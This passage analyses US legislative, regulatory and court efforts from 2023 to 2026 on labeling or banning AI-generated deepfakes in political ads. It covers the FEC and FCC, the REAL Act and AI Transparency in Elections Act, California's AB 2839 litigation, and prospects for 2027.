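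The bill's Senate sponsors evidently did not share Cooksey's view of what it implied. Two months after introducing it, Klobuchar, Booker and Bennet told the FEC that deceptive AI ads could let candidates commit fraud that the law already prohibited. Courts also generally give little weight to bills that Congress has not passed.

Cooksey's other examples were more relevant. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, for instance, would have prohibited materially deceptive AI media in federal campaigns, which is much closer to what Public Citizen wanted. But that bill would have applied to everybody, including outside groups that the existing ban does not cover, so its sponsors had reason to propose it even if they thought the FEC could already act against candidates. Cooksey's conclusion may well be right, but the support for it comes from the wording of the ban and the FEC's past decisions,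 and the pending bills add little.

### What the Democratic commissioners wanted

Weintraub accepted that the FEC's authority was limited but thought it could have done something useful within those limits, such as explaining how to recognize fraudulent misrepresentation, what effect a disclaimer has, and whether a deepfake must be "deliberately deceptive" to break the law. Campaign lawyers needed answers to these questions, and the interpretive rule addressed none of them. She also argued that the commission could have issued a rule before the November 2024 election if it had moved faster.

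Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, called the compromise "a small piece of the puzzle" and hoped Congress would pass something more comprehensive. They conceded that a "rogue actor" bent on influencing an election would probably ignore a disclaimer requirement.

### The Federal Communications Commission's attempt

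Meanwhile, on 25 July 2024, the FCC had voted to seek comment on its own labeling rule, which would have required television and radio broadcasters to announce on air when a political ad contained AI-generated content and to record this in their political advertising files. Because the rule would have applied to broadcasters, it could have covered outside groups' ads about political issues that FECA does not regulate. Unlike the REAL Act, the rule would not have covered online ads.

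The FEC's leaders disagreed about the FCC's proposal before the FCC published it. Cooksey wrote to the FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, on 3 June that the plan intruded on the FEC's authority and could confuse voters and campaigns before the election. Weintraub wrote three days later to welcome the FCC's expertise. Carr (2024), a Republican member of the FCC, dissented from the proposal on much the same grounds as Cooksey. The Institute for Free Speech objected in its *Comments to the FCC on Proposed A.I. Rulemaking* that the definition of AI-generated content, which covered material made "using computational technology", was far too broad. Chilson had made a similar complaint about the REAL Act.

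The FCC did not adopt the rule before the election. Carr became its chair in January 2025, and the proposal appears to have gone no further.

### An agency without a quorum

The FEC had promised to judge AI cases one by one, which it can do only with at least four commissioners. Early in 2025 President Trump fired Weintraub, and two Republican commissioners resigned. The departure of the second, Dickerson, left the agency with fewer than four members from 30 April. Trainor left in October, leaving only Broussard and Lindenbaum.

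Without a quorum, the FEC cannot issue rules or enforce campaign finance law. Garrett (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, notes that the law stays in force and that the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. The commission therefore had about seven months to apply its interpretive rule, and it could not act on any complaint about an AI ad during the 2026 midterms. If Congress had passed the REAL Act, advertisers would have had a duty to label their ads, but the FEC could not have opened an investigation to enforce it.

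Trump nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026. The Senate Rules Committee advanced them on a party-line vote on 1 December, and the full Senate was due to vote on 7 December. Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that the FEC by then had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Confirmation would give the commission two Democrats and two Republicans. Any decision would still require four votes, so all four commissioners would have to agree before the FEC could write a rule on AI or penalize anyone for a deepfake.

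## What happened in Congress

Neither version of the REAL Act received a committee vote, and both lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. In a September 2024 survey, the Congressional Research Service (2024) listed them among twelve bills from that Congress on deepfakes or AI in federal campaigns. None of the twelve became law.

As chair of the Rules Committee, Klobuchar could have put the Senate bill to a vote. Instead, she wrote a replacement that a Republican was willing to sponsor.

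### A successor with a Republican sponsor

Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee was another critic at the committee's September 2023 hearing on AI and elections. He attacked the pending bills for their vague definitions, as the Republican leader in the Senate, Mitch McConnell, recalled in *McConnell Opening Remarks At Rules Committee Markup On A.I. In Political Speech* (2024). After the hearing, Klobuchar stressed that witnesses from both parties had agreed AI was a threat to elections. But she accepted part of the criticism. She later told the Senate that her new bill exempted minor uses of AI because of what the committee had heard, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024).

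Klobuchar introduced the AI Transparency in Elections Act, S. 3875, on 6 March 2024 with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican. Murkowski's case for the new bill was that it applied only when ads used AI "in a significant way" (Senator Murkowski's office, *Murkowski, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Require Transparency in Political Ads*, 2024).

| | REAL Act | AI Transparency in Elections Act |
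|---|---|---|
| Content that needs a notice | Images and video made "in whole or in part" with generative AI | Images, video and audio that generative AI created or materially altered |
| Minor edits | No exception | Exempt if they do not fundamentally change what a reasonable person would understand |
| Definition of AI content | Left to the FEC | Written into the bill, with detailed criteria left to the FEC |
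| When an outside group's ad counts because it names a candidate | 30 days before a primary and 60 days before a general election | From 120 days before a primary until the general election |
| Written notice on a video (safe harbor) | At least 4 seconds | Throughout the video |
| Spoken notice (safe harbor) | At least 3 seconds | At least 4 seconds, naming whoever paid |
| Deadline for FEC rules | 120 days | 90 days |

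The US Senate's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024) addressed Chilson's examples fairly well. An editor could have used AI to replace power lines with blue sky without adding a notice. However, an edit had to meet two conditions to qualify for this exception. If a campaign used AI to crop a photograph so that it seemed to show something else, the ad would still have needed a notice.

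The bill also addressed sound, which the REAL Act did not cover. It included telephone banks and treated the use of a candidate's voice as a reference to that candidate, so it would have applied to the fake Biden call in New Hampshire.

Klobuchar's second bill covered a narrower range of content, but its window for ads that named a candidate was much longer. Texas held its 2024 primaries on 5 March, so the window for that year's Senate race would have lasted a year, compared with 90 days under the REAL Act. The bill was weaker outside that window because it dropped the rule that a political committee's public ads are always covered. "Beat Biden" came out nine months before the first primary, so a similar ad would have needed a notice only if it expressly urged Biden's defeat or asked for money.

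S. 3875 also did not change FECA's definition of an electioneering communication. An outside group that bought an online ad might have had to label AI content but would have had no new duty to report its spending.

Klobuchar and Murkowski wanted the FEC to act faster too. Their bill would have let the commission fine advertisers up to $50,000 per ad under a published scale, and an advertiser who failed to answer a complaint in time would have been treated as admitting the facts alleged. FECA normally lets people sue the FEC if it has not acted on their complaint within 120 days. The bill cut that to 45 days, which would still have been too slow for an ad released in October. It kept the FEC's four-vote requirement.

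### A label or a ban

Klobuchar was also promoting the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, S. 2770, which she had introduced in September 2023 with Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins and Democrat Chris Coons. The bill would have banned certain deepfakes of federal candidates used to influence an election or raise money.

Senator Amy Klobuchar reintroduced the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* in 2025 as S. 1213, with Bennet as an additional sponsor. The bill would let a candidate shown in a deceptive deepfake sue to stop its distribution and claim damages. Its ban covers unpaid posts as well as ads. It has no general exception for labeled material, although a prominent label might persuade a court that no reasonable viewer would have been fooled.

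Unlike the ban, the label bill did not exempt satire and parody. Klobuchar considered this an advantage, arguing that voters would at least learn that a satirical ad was AI-generated, Feiner (2024) reported for The Verge.

### The committee vote

The Rules Committee approved both bills on 15 May 2024, each by 9 votes to 2. Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills* (2024) reports that both votes followed party lines, so no Republican voted for either bill. The bills' Republican sponsors did not sit on the committee. The tally understated the opposition because it left out absent senators who voted by proxy, including McConnell and Ted Cruz, who were both against, according to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security* (2024).

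A third bill, which asked a federal agency to write voluntary AI guidelines for election officials, passed 11–0.

Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, said the label and the ban were "over-inclusive" and would cover speech that FECA had never regulated. This was true of the label bill, whose long window would have covered many outside groups' ads that needed no disclaimer under existing law. She also argued that states should regulate their own elections and that their laws already gave campaigns quick ways to remove fraudulent or defamatory ads. That argument is weaker for federal races, because some state deepfake laws don't cover them.

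In his written statement, McConnell mainly objected that the country already had a well-developed system for challenging false ads, and that politicians would get "another tool to take down speech they don't like". The second objection was reasonable for the ban, but the label bill gave nobody the power to remove an ad. The existing system also has a large gap, because federal law forbids broadcasters from censoring a candidate's own ads.

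His other objection was to labels. Political disclaimers had always told voters who was paying for an ad or endorsing it, he wrote, and Congress had never used them to regulate content. He is right about the history, and the Congressional Research Service had warned, when it considered the REAL Act, that the difference between identifying a sponsor and regulating content matters legally. It is less clear that an AI notice regulates content in the sense he meant, since an advertiser could still show whatever it liked.

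The committee made only one substantive change to the labeling bill. As introduced, the bill applied to any covered communication with AI content. The amended version applied only when someone "makes a disbursement" to finance such a communication, which excluded posts that cost nothing.

The vote made the bill's prospects look poor. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats and their allies held 51 seats. On the day of the vote, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues from both parties published a plan for AI legislation. The plan listed elections as a priority but, according to The Hill's *Election-related AI bills test bipartisan support for regulation* (2024), backed no particular election bill.

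In the House, Joe Morelle of New York, the senior Democrat on the Committee on House Administration, introduced a bill with the same title and purpose on 7 June. POPVOX's *H.R. 8668 AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024) lists Morelle as the bill's only sponsor and shows no action after its referral to that committee.

### The Harris parody and the floor attempt

On 26 July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a fake campaign ad for Vice President Kamala Harris. An AI imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, shared the video there the same day. According to Kohls's later court complaint, Musk's post drew more than 100 million views.

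Five days later, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass S. 3875 by unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. She used the Harris video as her main example. Because it was a parody, the ban would not have covered it, but she said it should have carried a disclaimer even under X's own rules. People who heard only a few sentences might think Harris had really said them.

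The committee's version of her bill applied only to communications that someone had paid for, and Kohls had posted the video she used as an example to his own accounts. The bill would probably not have required a notice on the video unless the FEC had counted the cost of making it.

Klobuchar also pointed out that Republican states had acted while the Senate had not. Ron DeSantis, whose presidential campaign had circulated the fake images of Trump and Fauci, had signed Florida's labeling law.

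Fischer's objection alone was enough to stop the bill. She said that it echoed the Honest Ads Act and the DISCLOSE Act, a long-standing Democratic proposal to make outside groups name their large donors, and that Klobuchar was trying to "recycle an already failed proposal" with a definition of AI added. Chilson had made a similar complaint about the REAL Act, with better reason, because Klobuchar's new bill had dropped the changes to the electioneering rules that came from the Honest Ads Act and did not require anyone to disclose donors.

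Klobuchar said she still hoped to reach an agreement with Fischer in the fall, at least on disclaimers. The Senate never voted on the bill, and both it and the REAL Act lapsed in January 2025.

### Label laws in court

Klobuchar told the Senate that her bill stood on "solid Constitutional ground" because the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws. The most detailed rulings on AI labels have come from a California case that Kohls brought over the Harris video.

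California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had written in response to the video that manipulating a voice in such an ad "should be illegal". He signed AB 2839 on 17 September 2024, and Kohls sued the same day. Legislators had introduced the bill in February, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) pointed out, so the law was not simply a reaction to Kohls.

AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing realistic fake media of a candidate that was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. The prohibition began 120 days before an election. Satire was legal only with a label, in letters no smaller than the largest text in the video. Anybody who received an unlawful video could sue for damages.

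Judge John Mendez blocked the law on 2 October 2024. He wrote that most of it acted as "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press in Fortune, 2024). The required label would have filled the whole screen in many of Kohls's videos and made them "almost unviewable" (Mealey's, *Judge Grants Injunction*). But Mendez thought a labeling requirement could be constitutional "if narrowly tailored enough" (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2024).

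Mendez's final ruling, on 29 August 2025, was less encouraging. California had asked him to judge its label under the more lenient test that courts use for campaign finance disclosures. In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), he refused, reasoning that satire is creative work and any compelled words intrude on it. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He added that even if the label were comparable to those disclosures, a law that compels disclosure in noncommercial speech must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

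California also proposed to save the label requirement by dropping its rule on letter size. Mendez rejected this because the state would then require labels on jokes but not on more harmful fakes meant to deceive. His order protected only the people and companies that had sued from enforcement of AB 2839.

The REAL Act would have avoided several of these problems. It banned nothing and applied mainly to paid ads. It also treated flattering and hostile images alike, whereas Mendez found that California had discriminated by viewpoint because it punished only fakes that harmed a candidate. An ad met the bill's safe harbor if the label's letters were as large as most of the ad's text and, in a video, stayed on screen for at least four seconds. S. 3875 allowed text of any clearly readable size, but a video met its safe harbor only if the label stayed on screen throughout.

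Either bill's labeling requirement would have been harder to defend for small online ads. Mendez cited an earlier appeals court decision against San Francisco, which had tried to make certain advertisers devote 20 percent of each ad to a warning. A boxed AI notice in a small banner could easily take up that much space. Neither bill exempted satire, so a group that paid to promote a comic video could have raised the same objection as Kohls.

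Mendez's view that strict scrutiny applies is a more serious problem for Klobuchar's argument, because it would cover a label of any size. But a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court used a more lenient test for disclaimers on election ads in *Citizens United*. A federal notice on paid campaign ads would therefore have had a much better chance of surviving in court than California's law. Klobuchar was still too confident, since no Supreme Court ruling had dealt with a notice about how an ad was made.

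California's appeal may not settle the free speech question. The state appealed in September 2025 to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers, describes a March 2026 answering brief on a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove deceptive election content. Mendez had also ruled against that law, but Legal Newsline reported that he did so without deciding the free speech question.

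### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have reintroduced the REAL Act. Klobuchar reintroduced the ban in 2025, in a new Congress where Republicans controlled both houses. The bill, S. 1213, went to the Rules Committee on 31 March, and LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) records no further action. Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced a House version that September.

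The labeling proposal returned to Congress on 23 July 2026, when Morelle introduced the US House of Representatives' *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026) as H.R. 9922. It has the same official title as the 2024 bill. Its provisions, as summarized by the bill-tracking service PRIA in *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026), match those of S. 3875, including the $50,000 limit on fines and the 45-day period. Four other Democrats, including Johnson, cosponsored it from the start, and a fifth joined in August. It went to the Committee on House Administration, where the REAL Act had stalled three years earlier.

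The AI Ads Act followed within days. Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, proposed to change FECA's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, which Public Citizen had asked the FEC to apply to deepfakes. According to *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, the bill would state that the ban includes AI-generated content. The FEC had already accepted in 2024 that it does, so two other changes matter more. The ban would apply to everyone who falsely claims to act for a candidate, including outside groups, and the misrepresentation would no longer have to be damaging. Public Citizen supports the bill.

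Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon proposed another bill, the *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026*, which would ban false AI-generated election media and restrict challenges to voter registrations. Welch, who had sponsored the REAL Act, is one of its sponsors.

### Prospects for 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, so Morelle and the others will have to reintroduce theirs. But Morelle is in line to chair the committee that has held every House version of the labeling bill. Before the election, he told Axios that regulating AI in campaigns would "absolutely" be a priority, and that he had discussed his disclosure bill with people in the AI industry (*Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads*, 2026).

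In a 2026 Kentucky primary, one ad used fake footage of Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, checking into a hotel with two Democratic congresswomen. Its makers called it satire. Another ad showed Massie's opponent, Ed Gallrein, abandoning Trump in a foxhole, with no apparent disclosure. The label in Morelle's bill would apply to both kinds of ad, while a ban with an exception for satire might not cover the first.

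The election result also makes Congress less likely to preempt state AI laws. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, wrote that it upended Republican plans to do so. That would leave the existing state label rules in place while Congress debates a federal one.

A label bill will be harder to pass in the Senate, where it would need 60 votes, than in the House. It would then need President Trump's signature. Murkowski is the only Republican to have sponsored one, and her party now has a larger stake in the technology. Axios found that Republicans had made most of the AI campaign material in the midterms, and the party's Senate campaign committee had produced deepfakes of Schumer and of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas. The bill may also need a new Democratic sponsor in the Senate, because Klobuchar entered the race for governor of Minnesota in January 2026 and Bennet had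 entered Colorado's the year before.
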